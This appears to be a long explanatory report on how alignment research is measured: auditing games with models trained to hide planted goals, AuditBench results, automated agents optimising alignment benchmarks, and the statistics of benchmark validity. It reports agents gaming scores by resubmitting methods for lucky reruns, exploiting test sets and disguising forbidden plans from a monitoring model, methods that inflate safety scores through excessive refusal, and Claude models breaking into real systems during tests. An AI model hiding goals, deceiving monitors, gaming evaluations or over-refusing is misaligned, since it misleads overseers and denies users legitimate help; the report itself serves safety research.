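This gives researchers a number to improve, but a description can score well and still contain falsehoods. One description mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which the model had never read. Anyone can catch that mistake by checking the text, but an invented motive is much harder to detect. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while coding, the descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, although it never said so. Anthropic looks for other evidence before it fully trusts such findings, and researchers have to judge how much evidence is enough.

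Conceptual work on future systems is the furthest from having a metric. It includes threat models, which describe how an AI system could come to cause harm, and safety cases, which argue that a particular system is safe enough to use. A company can measure how often its current model lies, but not whether a far more capable successor would have reasons to lie that the current model lacks, because testing that requires building the successor.

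Carlsmith expects some conceptual work to be necessary before anyone can safely build AI that far exceeds human abilities. He is cautiously optimistic that experimental research will be enough to build systems that do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and that these systems could then help with the conceptual work. If he is right, the lack of a metric for conceptual work is less urgent, but his forecast is also a conceptual claim that nobody can test yet.

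### Planting the answer

Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed a metric for one of these areas, alignment auditing, in August 2025. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* lists several problems with not having one: newcomers don't know what to work on, the field defers to a few leading figures who disagree with each other, and researchers may learn whether a project succeeded only from how people receive the paper.

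His proposal builds on a test called an auditing game:

1. Researchers train a model to have a hidden goal or habit, and usually also train it not to admit this.
2. An AI agent that hasn't been told the secret investigates the model by chatting with it and using whatever tools the researchers provide.
3. The agent says what it thinks is wrong, and a grader compares its answer with the planted goal.
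4. The researchers repeat the game many times with and without a particular tool. The tool's score is the difference in the agent's success rate.

On this view, an auditing researcher's job is to build tools that raise an agent's success rate on a standard set of test models. For example, a researcher with a new method for comparing two models would give it to the agent and see whether the agent finds more hidden problems.

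Anthropic trained the first high-quality test model to exploit mistakes made by reward models, the automatic scorers that developers use in training. The test model had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, because it had learned that reward models would score them highly. Three of four human teams worked out this hidden goal, but people can take the test only once because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can start each attempt with no memory of the last one, so a single researcher can rerun the test throughout a project.

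Marks claims only that this metric is the right kind of measure. In 2025 there was only one good test model for open-ended audits, and his team used it both to improve the agent and to measure its performance. Using the same model for both is especially risky in auditing, because most of the work is thinking of the right hypothesis. A researcher who knows that a model sabotages its successor's training might write instructions that nudge the agent to look for sabotage.

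Marks also wanted tests based on faults nobody had planted, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. These tests would be more realistic, but researchers couldn't be sure they knew all of such a model's faults, so they couldn't tell how much an auditor had missed.

### The dispute over the metric

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Marks's post that science driven by raising a number is a contradiction in terms. He argues that the greatest advances give people new concepts, and nobody can say beforehand which problems those concepts will solve. Biologists before Darwin couldn't have listed the puzzles that evolution would explain. In his view, if physicists after Galileo had agreed to maximise some number, they would have lost most later progress because they couldn't have known which number mattered.

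Marks and Ngo both think bad metrics are worse than none, but Ngo wants new researchers to concentrate on understanding misalignment better than anyone else, rather than on raising a score that someone else designed. He thinks the uncertainty Marks hopes to reduce is the right state of mind in such a confusing field.

Marks replied that he was defending one specific metric, which he had arrived at after long work on audits, and that he would not expect a general call for metrics to go well. He also argued that a real insight should let people do something new, as when physicists in 1945 showed that they understood the atom by producing a bigger explosion per gram than their predecessors had thought possible. He asked for objections to his specific metric, and Ngo's comments contain few.

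Marks's argument is stronger than Ngo's, at least for tools, because a tool based on a deep theory of how models form goals can compete on the same test as one found by trial and error. Ngo's worry applies more to theories that take years to produce a tool. They would score nothing in the meantime, so a field that allocated people and money by audit scores might abandon them.

In a comment, Fabien Roger contrasted auditing with the small, stackable gains of capability research. He expected a given tool to succeed nearly always or almost never on a given test model, so he cared much less about raising the success rate from 50% to 60% than about finding a tool that obviously works where others fail. In capability research, a gain on one benchmark usually comes with gains on others, but Roger expected auditing tools to do well on some test models and badly on others. He thought most of the value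 lay in building good test models, and that AI agents were useful mainly as a final check. Marks agreed that the test models were the hard part, but answered that without agents nobody could repeat the auditing games or use the success rate as a metric.

Greenblatt found the proposal reasonable, but his largest concern was that test models would differ too much from the dangerous cases. Current models are bad at concealing a secret aim consistently, so an auditor can often expose it by trying many prompts. Greenblatt doesn't expect this to work on the systems that worry him most, so hill-climbing on today's test models could favour the wrong tools. He also pointed out that a tool that helps an AI auditor by saving it effort might add little for a human auditor, who could simply try harder.

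He added that good test models had been very difficult to build. Marks confirmed this, estimating that the first had taken 8 to 12 person-months. He guessed that he could build another of similar quality in 1.5 to 3 person-months, partly because about 30% of the original time had probably gone into a training method he could reuse. Without that 30%, the work would still take 5.6 to 8.4 person-months, so most of the expected reduction must come from elsewhere, such as experience. If the guess is right, this is a small case of compounding, since work on one test model made the next much faster to build.

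### What AuditBench found

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) supplied many of the missing test models. It contains 56 models, made by planting each of 14 behaviours in four versions of an open model. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is writing code that passes an impossible test by including the expected answers.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that describe the model behaving that way. They then trained each model not to admit to the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

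| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Making the model continue raw text, with a second AI writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with a second AI writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a second AI writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| One of these three techniques without the second AI | 34.5–35.0% |
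| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best technique, raw text completion, didn't help when the agent had to operate it alone, mostly because the agent never used it in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted the agent. For example, models with activations altered to make them more honest often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated those faults.

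Much of the best tool's success depended on how the researchers had built the test models. It won 87% and 83% of games against the two groups trained on documents about their own bad behaviour, which implies an average of about 31% against the other two. A model trained this way may well produce something similar to those documents when asked to continue a text, but a model that acquired a bad goal by accident would probably not have been trained on any.

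Gains on easy models also did not carry over to hard ones. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the document-trained models with weaker training against confession, but lowered it by about 4 points when that training was stronger. On the hardest group, trained with example conversations and the stronger training against confession, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

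These results support much of what Roger predicted. In one group of models, the agent recognised opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised that to 14, and two of the prompting tools raised it to 15. Petri's summaries raised detection of excessive deference to users from 17 of 64 runs to 41, but lowered detection of an animal welfare bias from 60 to 37. An average over all 56 models hides these large gains and losses. Still, 41 out of 64 is far from both 0% and 100%, so the graded scores Marks wanted do carry some information.

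Some audits may fail because the test model rarely shows the behaviour planted in it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 models from a smaller AuditBench series. Only seven showed their planted behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the original model did.

### Have the scores risen?

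The best AuditBench score has barely changed since the first results. In *Introspection Adapters* (April 2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues described an adapter, a small set of added weights that makes a model report what it has learned. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of models and trained a single adapter to make each model describe its own. They then attached the adapter to models that had not been used to train it.

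With this tool, the agent won 59% of AuditBench games, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in the same comparison. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for raw text completion, which would reduce the improvement to one point. Even if the 896 games behind each score were independent, chance could move each score by about three points either way.

The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. On an open copy of Marks's original test model, it revealed 16 of 52 known habits, while the unmodified model revealed two. The adapter never revealed the goal behind those habits, which an auditor would most want to know.

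*WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) improved the method in November. An adapter trained on the 520 models that Shenoy and colleagues had released soon memorised them. To add variety without training more models, Boëlle and colleagues averaged the weights of pairs of models and trained the adapter to describe the behaviours of both models in each pair. On AuditBench's smaller models, the share of correct self-descriptions rose by 4.7 percentage points, from about 15% to 20%. On the group that was hardest for this method, the gain was only 0.4 points.

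This is one of the clearest examples of auditing research building on earlier work. Shenoy and colleagues extended a method by Goel and colleagues, and Boëlle and colleagues could reuse their models and a public benchmark. But Boëlle and colleagues scored the model's self-descriptions rather than an agent's success at auditing. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often fail to use accurate evidence, so better self-descriptions may not lead to more successful audits.

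Progress has been more obvious on a version of the original auditing game made harder by not letting the auditor search the model's training data. Anthropic reports that an auditor using natural language autoencoders found the hidden goal 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for other interpretability tools. That is at least a fourfold improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of games.

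Activation oracles have improved through several changes combined, much as capability researchers improve their models. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes training on better conversations and on text the model had written itself, reading activations from several layers, and strengthening the signal fed to the oracle. The new oracle scored higher overall and invented fewer details, and the better conversations contributed most. These scores need careful interpretation because an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that, in which case its answers contain nothing that a reader of the text wouldn't know.

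An improvement on one test can also come with losses on others, so a team that measures only the first test may keep a change that lowers the average. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), researchers trained an activation oracle on data they had designed for a different tool. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, detection of reward hacking rose from 0.81 to 0.95. Scores on the other four tests fell, including sycophancy, which went from 0.83 to 0.76, and the average dropped from 0.85 to 0.82.

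### Planted faults and natural ones

Greenblatt's doubt about test models now has experimental support. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Activation oracles identified the habit 41% of the time on average, but the rate was only 16% when a model had learned the habit solely by imitating the answers of another model that already had it.

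One of the seven methods mixed the habit into the ordinary training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which is closer to how a real fault might arise. Models made this way were often among the hardest to read. The experiments used models with only about a billion parameters, so the exact rates may not apply to larger ones. But a tool's score depends on how researchers planted the fault as well as how good the tool is. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models built in many different ways.

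*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used no planted faults. Its system gives a model tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An AI investigator looks for surprising answers, then edits the prompts to find out what caused them. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names had caused most of the mistakes.

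Each investigation costs about $1–2 and uses experiments to produce an answer key. Karvonen and colleagues used these answers to test three interpretability tools, including activation oracles and natural language autoencoders. An AI predictor read a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games, but none made the predictor more accurate than it was with the conversation alone. Letting Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising how the predictor used each tool didn't help either.

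The researchers suggest that planted faults are easier to diagnose because they leave something out of place. If a model is hiding a secret word, a tool may detect that word in its activations even though it appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural mistake is usually visible in the prompt, but it is hard to tell which part mattered. When the researchers checked the autoencoder's descriptions for edits that did change the behaviour, only 0.6% of cases explicitly stated what caused what.

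The tools may still be useful for audits, because predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a hidden goal. These predictions don't require a tool, since running the edited prompt gives the answer. Karvonen and colleagues offer the test as a proxy for questions that no such experiment can settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour. A tool that passed would deserve more trust on those questions, but experts would still have to judge how much more.

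## What happened when AI agents optimised alignment benchmarks?

In two studies Anthropic published in 2026, AI agents spent days trying training methods and keeping whatever raised an alignment score. They outscored human researchers in both, although the humans had far fewer attempts. In the second study, the gains also carried over to tests the agents had never seen. Gains accumulated within each run, and some added to one another. But most of the improvement came early, and neither study shows that earlier gains made later ones easier to find.

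### Learning from a weak teacher

The earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April), was about weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weak teacher model trains a stronger student. The teacher represents people, and the student represents future systems that outperform them. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. In the main task, a model reads two chatbot answers and predicts which one people preferred.

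The student trains on the teacher's labels, some of which are wrong. Its score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the student's accuracy when trained on correct labels. For example, if the teacher's accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half of the gap.

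Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best one recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97%. Their work cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees. The agents shared their findings and code, and each started from a different vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. Without those suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the humans.

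The 97% probably overstates how well the best method works. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so in practice they were tuning their methods on the test set. They used several tricks that the researchers had not foreseen. One was to train many copies of a model from different random starting points, keep the luckiest and use it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. On a maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and it ignored the teacher.

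Results on other datasets showed more clearly what the agents had found. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on maths problems and 47% on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best method recovered 75% on maths but made the student worse on code.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, then combines the label with the student's prediction. It had recovered 78% of the gap in the original task, but here it gained only half a point, which could easily be chance. The student's predictions on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of eliciting those predictions would have helped,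 but they conclude that agents tend to exploit features specific to the models and data they work with.

### Ten failures, several tests each

In August, Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by making agents improve several benchmarks at once. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, because agents are riskier to use on research that people can't easily check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that agents doing such research will make systematic errors that nobody detects.

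Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel, for up to 48 hours. They started with a survey of published methods that four other agents had compiled. In each round, an agent looked at the leaderboard, chose an idea and wrote a short paper about it before it had any results. A monitoring model then read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark questions or copied answers from a stronger model. If the method passed, the agent used it to train a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the result and the code went to a forum that all five agents could read.

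Three to five benchmarks determined the score for each failure. The jailbreak benchmarks, for example, used three kinds of attack: strings of odd text, role-play and rewording. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

c = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

It then combined the n benchmarks with a geometric mean:

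G = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

A method that closes 50%, 50% and 0% of three gaps scores zero, although its ordinary average is 33%. One that closes 40%, 30% and 20% has a lower average, 30%, but scores about 29%. An agent therefore can't make up for failing on one benchmark by doing very well on the others.

Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. They used a capability check to disqualify any method that clearly damaged general knowledge, school maths or instruction-following.

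The best score rose over the course of the run for all ten failures.

| Failure | What the model did wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploited a proxy instead of doing what the user wanted | 96% |
| Deception | Said things it knew to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Followed instructions hidden in material it was reading | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complied with harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
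| Social bias | Let a person's demographic group shape what it wrote | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealed or used personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Took harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Made claims that its source didn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answered confidently when it didn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gave up a true answer to agree with the user | 26% |

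These scores are somewhat inflated, because most are the best of 150 or more noisy measurements. If 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 3 points, the highest-scoring method would look about 8 points better than it was.

Instruction-following also got worse in all ten runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The capability check couldn't detect this because it rejects a method only if the score falls by more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of these losses could be chance, but it is hard to believe that all ten were. The winning method against reward hacking also lost 10 points on school maths. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the first version of the study, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, says that the methods preserved general capability. The revised version says that they largely preserved it.

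### Did the gains carry over?

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, which always tested the same kind of failure in a new setting. For prompt injection, it tested a model that was using tools, which none of the visible benchmarks did. The hidden benchmark didn't test for related failures, so a method that stopped a model from lying under pressure might not stop it from lying when a user told it to.

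Chen and colleagues then applied a leading method for each failure to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about the biggest commercial models. The researchers also ran audits with Petri, in which an AI auditor invents new scenarios to provoke the failure and a judge scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison. These audits are the cleanest evidence in the main experiments because neither the agents nor the researchers had used them to choose a method.

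For two failures, the researchers audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, where lower is better. A method near the bottom made the score slightly worse, at 8.1. A method from the middle lowered it to 5.4, and the winner did no better, at 5.7. On prompt injection, the middle method improved the score by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner.

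The later gains in benchmark scores may therefore not have made the models much safer. There may also be a limit to how safe half an hour of training can make a small model. Because only four methods were audited for each failure, Chen and colleagues treat the pattern as an open question.

The researchers also tested what happens when agents have only one benchmark to optimise. A team of agents working on prompt injection closed 71% of the gap on its benchmark, and its winning method closed 69% on the tool-using test. But on two benchmarks the team had never seen, the method closed only 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−12%).

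A larger version of this experiment used three teams of eight agents, each optimising a different jailbreak benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the average change on three unseen benchmarks was close to zero. Within days, the teams also found many methods that worked mainly by refusing more, a kind of false progress that early safety tests also rewarded. On one benchmark, methods that failed a check for false refusals had closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for those that passed. The worst of the rejected models complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

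### Against human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each published on at least one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. Chen's team then tested the ideas on the same models and benchmarks, covering seven of the ten failures.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven benchmarks, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the six human ideas averaged 20%, but the agents' best method did only about 20% better than the best human idea.

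The people never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents could try again more than a hundred times. This is a severe handicap because even a promising idea scores zero if it fails on one benchmark. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. But the agents needed almost ten hours to beat the best human idea on deception and more than fourteen on jailbreaks, so a person's good first guess matched many hours of automated trial and error. An agent can keep working, though, and costs about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with the $150 an hour the researchers paid people.

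Starting from human ideas didn't help the agents. In 30 runs, Chen and colleagues told the agents to begin by implementing one of the human proposals, and these runs did about as well as 30 runs without one. Giving each of five agents a different proposal didn't help either, because within about 20 methods their ideas were no more varied than those of other teams. In the April study, by contrast, varied starting points had helped a lot.

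The agents mostly refined what people had already invented, so their results don't show that they could do without human research. Every run began with a survey of published work, and on sycophancy 98% of the agents' methods used the same published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

### Did the gains compound?

Gains accumulated within a run. The forum kept every result and its code, so an agent could start from the best method so far. When Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy search without the forum, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap in their first 150 scored methods, compared with 23.3% when they could read each other's results.

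That looks like a benefit from sharing, but there was only one run of each kind, and repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than six points. In the same experiments, the score rose to 29.4% when the agents lost internet access but kept the literature survey. Losing a useful tool probably didn't make them better at research, so a six-point difference in either direction could be luck.

If gains stack, we would expect methods to grow more complex as agents add one useful piece to another. An AI model graded the complexity of every method, and the grades rose over time for all ten failures. But among methods from the same stage of a run, the more complex ones scored hardly any better, and for some failures they scored worse, so some of the added pieces may have done nothing. In the April study, complexity levelled off while the score kept rising.

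A different experiment on sycophancy is better evidence of stacking. When the agents could only train the model on example answers, their best method closed 4.5% of the gap. When they could also use self-distillation, in which a model learns to match the output of a frozen copy of itself, the best score rose to 18.7%. With no restrictions, it reached 26.4% over the full run. The winning unrestricted method used activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity, to make the frozen copy less sycophantic before the model learned from it. The two techniques therefore probably achieved more together than either would have alone. These were also single runs, but the first increase was fourfold, which is harder to attribute to chance.

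The agents' progress showed no sign of accelerating. Averaged over the ten failures, they reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, so the average attempt in that quarter raised the score about twelve times as much as the average later attempt. Progress in OpenAI's contest to train a small language model slowed in much the same way.

Two days is a short time to look for acceleration, and a score capped at 100% has to level off eventually. A better test would be whether the methods found for one failure make the next quicker to fix. Chen and colleagues couldn't measure this because their main experiments treated the failures separately. After the April study, Anthropic suggested one way alignment gains could compound. Better weak-to-strong methods could help train agents to judge research that has no clear score, and those agents could then take on more of the alignment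 work. So far the methods haven't transferred reliably enough to try this.

### Repairing ten behaviours at once

Fixing one failure at a time could make others worse without anyone noticing, so Chen and colleagues ran two searches that scored ten behaviours together, from deception to child safety. The searches used Petri audits instead of the benchmarks. They covered models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and twelve agents worked on each model for a week.

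With ten behaviours, almost every method would score zero on a plain geometric mean. The researchers instead took the geometric mean over the behaviours that improved and multiplied it by the share that improved. A method that closes 40% of the gap on only five of the ten behaviours therefore scores 20%.

The best methods that passed every check scored 21.6% on the smaller model and 38.7% on the larger one. Fixes for different behaviours rarely interfered with each other. On the larger model, 141 of the 227 methods improved all ten behaviours, and none made any behaviour significantly worse. This is encouraging given Africa and Mani's finding that consistency training can reduce one failure and strengthen another, although the agents here could keep searching until they found combinations that worked.

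Safety conflicted with helpfulness. On the smaller model, 69 of the 73 rejected methods failed because they made the model refuse too many harmless requests. One of those 69 had scored 48%, more than twice the winning method's score. Progress also stopped early on the larger model, where none of the last 112 attempts, made over 80 hours, improved on the best earlier result.

The most ambitious experiment used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had been trained on some alignment-related data but had not received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method. After more than 50 attempts, training on its best dataset closed 65% of the safety gap in a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The dataset had only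 about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public data.

Anthropic describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the audit that produced the 65%, while production training has to shape the model's behaviour in general, including in situations this audit didn't cover. The gap between the two models might be wider on an audit that Sonnet 5 had never used. Still, the result shows that an agent can efficiently make large improvements to a model close to commercial quality.

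Alignment progress would compound if each aligned model could align a stronger successor in this way. The experiment covers one small step, from Sonnet 5, which scored 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, to the early Opus checkpoint, which scored 158. Sonnet 5's research skill also comes largely from capability progress, which speeds up capability research too.

None of these experiments tested whether the gains survive further training. This omission is serious because Guo and colleagues found that training on 100 ordinary questions and answers could undo most of a model's refusals. A developer might have to apply the agents' methods at the end of training, or reapply them after every later change.

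### Cheating and slower feedback

After each run, Claude models searched the agents' work, including their written reasoning, for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one cheating attempt, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on a leaderboard, and none became a winning method.

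The true number may be higher, since the monitor may have missed some cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning. A future agent that hid its plans could do more damage, for example by tampering with the scoring or reporting only its best runs. Chen and colleagues made cheating harder by storing the hidden benchmark under a separate user account, where the agents couldn't read it. The agents in the April study, which had fewer safeguards, also cheated in more inventive ways.

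Even honest agents need a score that responds quickly. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will get harder to improve as the remaining failures become rarer or take longer to appear. Some failures are so new or unusual that they have no benchmark, so an agent has nothing to optimise. Others may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days.

Trying 150 methods at 30 minutes each takes 75 hours of training on one chip. If each method needed a three-day trial to show whether it worked, the same search would take 450 days, or 90 days with five trials running in parallel. Capability researchers can often get results sooner, so alignment could keep improving and still fall further behind. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict which methods will work, so that agents can save the long trials for the most promising ones. They also want to find short tests that reliably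 predict the results of long trials.

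## What must a metric be like for gains to build on one another?

In Anthropic's experiments, agents could build on each other's results because a program scored every new method after about half an hour of training. Few alignment researchers have a score like that. If small gains are to add up, a metric needs seven properties:

1. People agree on what the right answer is.
2. The metric is precise enough to show small gains.
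3. Measuring is cheap, and other people can repeat it.
4. Gains carry over to other tests.
5. Researchers can separate gains from growth in general capability.
6. A second measure shows what each gain costs.
7. The metric stays valid after people start optimising for it.

### When the answer key is wrong

People who disagree about the right answer can't agree on whether a change helped, so one team will discard what another keeps. Even school maths tests have this problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, puts the share of invalid questions in nine popular benchmarks at 2% to 42%, with the highest share in GSM8K, a test of school maths.

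That 42% is almost certainly a mistake. The figures come from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which looked for questions whose results didn't fit the rest of the test, such as those that weaker models did better on. Experts then checked the 50 most suspicious questions on each benchmark. Any share of 50 questions is an even percentage, but the Index lists 9%, 23% and 31%, so it seems to have printed the number of faulty questions as a percentage. On GSM8K, 42 of the 50 suspicious questions were faulty, which is little evidence about the other 947.

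An earlier review had found 88 faulty questions in GSM8K, and the experts found 16 more, for a total of about 10%. Among the first 100 questions, about 30% were faulty, nearly all because the automatic grader rejected correct answers such as "$7.00" when the answer key had "$7". Revising the test moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place. A team that worked to raise its score on the original version might have spent its time teaching a model to format numbers.

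A model can also appear safe on a test because it doesn't understand the question. Nine of the 50 suspicious questions in AIR-Bench, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies, were faulty. One was a request, in slang, for a story about a scheming "bird", meaning a woman. Models that wrote about actual birds got better scores.

Opposite flaws can even cancel out. *BenchMarker* (2026) found at least one flaw in 84% of the questions it examined from MMLU, the broad exam. Questions with signs of contamination were easier for models, and questions with several writing flaws were harder. Overall, flawed questions were about as hard as sound ones, so a check on average difficulty would have missed both problems.

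### How many questions does a small gain need?

Suppose two models have the same true score p, and each answers n different questions. By chance alone, their measured scores will differ by up to this margin 95% of the time:

margin = 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

With 200 questions per model and scores near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between two models is about 10 points. A new model could score 9 points higher than the old one without being any better. Shrinking the margin to 2 points takes about 4,800 questions per model. Even then, a real 2-point gain would exceed the margin only half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 9,800 questions per model.

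A team with 200 questions might ignore the margin and keep every change that raises the score. If each change truly adds or removes 2 points, the team would keep 66% of the good changes and 34% of the bad ones. It would still make slow progress if half its ideas were good. If only one in ten were good, the model would get worse by about half a point per idea tried, even though every change the team kept had raised the score. With 4,800 questions, the team would keep 97.5% of the good changes and 2.5% of the bad ones, and the model would improve even if only one idea in ten were good.

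Comparing two models takes far fewer questions if both answer the same ones, because questions that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. If a change turns 6% of the answers from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong, about 960 questions bring the margin of error down to 2 points. Yet Stanford HAI reports that many widely used benchmarks still come with no test of statistical significance. It also finds that models now score near the maximum within months on some tests meant to stay hard for years. Adding questions of the same difficulty then barely helps to tell the best models apart.

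### Failures too rare for an average

Some failures matter even if they almost never happen. A model that fails once in 100,000 conversations has a 99% chance of a perfect score on a 1,000-question test. A model that fails a hundred times as often still has a 37% chance.

If the failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 100,000 trials takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, because a model failing at exactly that rate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. If one failure occurs, testers need about 474,000 trials in total. Hill-climbing takes even more, since detecting a fall from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000 requires about 2.3 million trials of each model.

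The grader also has to make fewer mistakes than the model. When AISI tested whether models would sabotage research unprompted, it traced every apparent case of sabotage to an error by the AI grader. If a grader wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 1,000 and the model fails 1 time in 100,000, about 99% of the flagged answers are false alarms.

A metric should count only trials in which the model has a chance to fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of 1 in 47,000. After discovering a fourth, it searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found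 no others as serious, which lowered the rate to 1 in 120 million. But most of the extra transcripts couldn't have contained such an incident, because only 9.2 million of the 481 million showed signs of internet access.

### The cost of a measurement

Running this many trials is practical when a program marks the answers, but not when each trial needs an expert, as in AISI's measure of the time to a universal jailbreak. If we again assume that an expert is equally likely to succeed in any minute of work, detecting a doubling in the time required takes about 16 independent experts per system, and detecting a 10% increase takes about 850. At seven hours each, 850 experts would work almost 6,000 hours on each system. Expert trials can therefore confirm a large improvement in security, but they take too much work to guide a team through many small ones.

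A test also needs fixed rules, or other people can't repeat it. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, note that jailbreak researchers have no established way to sample a model's answers or judge them, and that results can vary widely with these choices. If an attack works on 20% of attempts, a team that tries it once per request will report a 20% success rate, while a team that counts the best of ten attempts will report 89%.

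### From a score to a claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply validity theory to benchmarks. Psychologists developed the theory for intelligence tests and exams. On this view, a score supports a conclusion only under certain assumptions, and researchers have to state those assumptions, look for evidence for and against them, and narrow the conclusion if the evidence is weak.

Suppose a model refuses 2% of the harmless prompts on a benchmark. Researchers can conclude that it would refuse about 2% of similar prompts if the test is large enough, the prompts are independent of the model (so not part of its training data), and future prompts come from the same population. To conclude that the model rarely refuses other kinds of harmless requests, they need results from other tests. To conclude that it has good judgement about harm, they also need an argument that refusing the right prompts amounts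 to good judgement.

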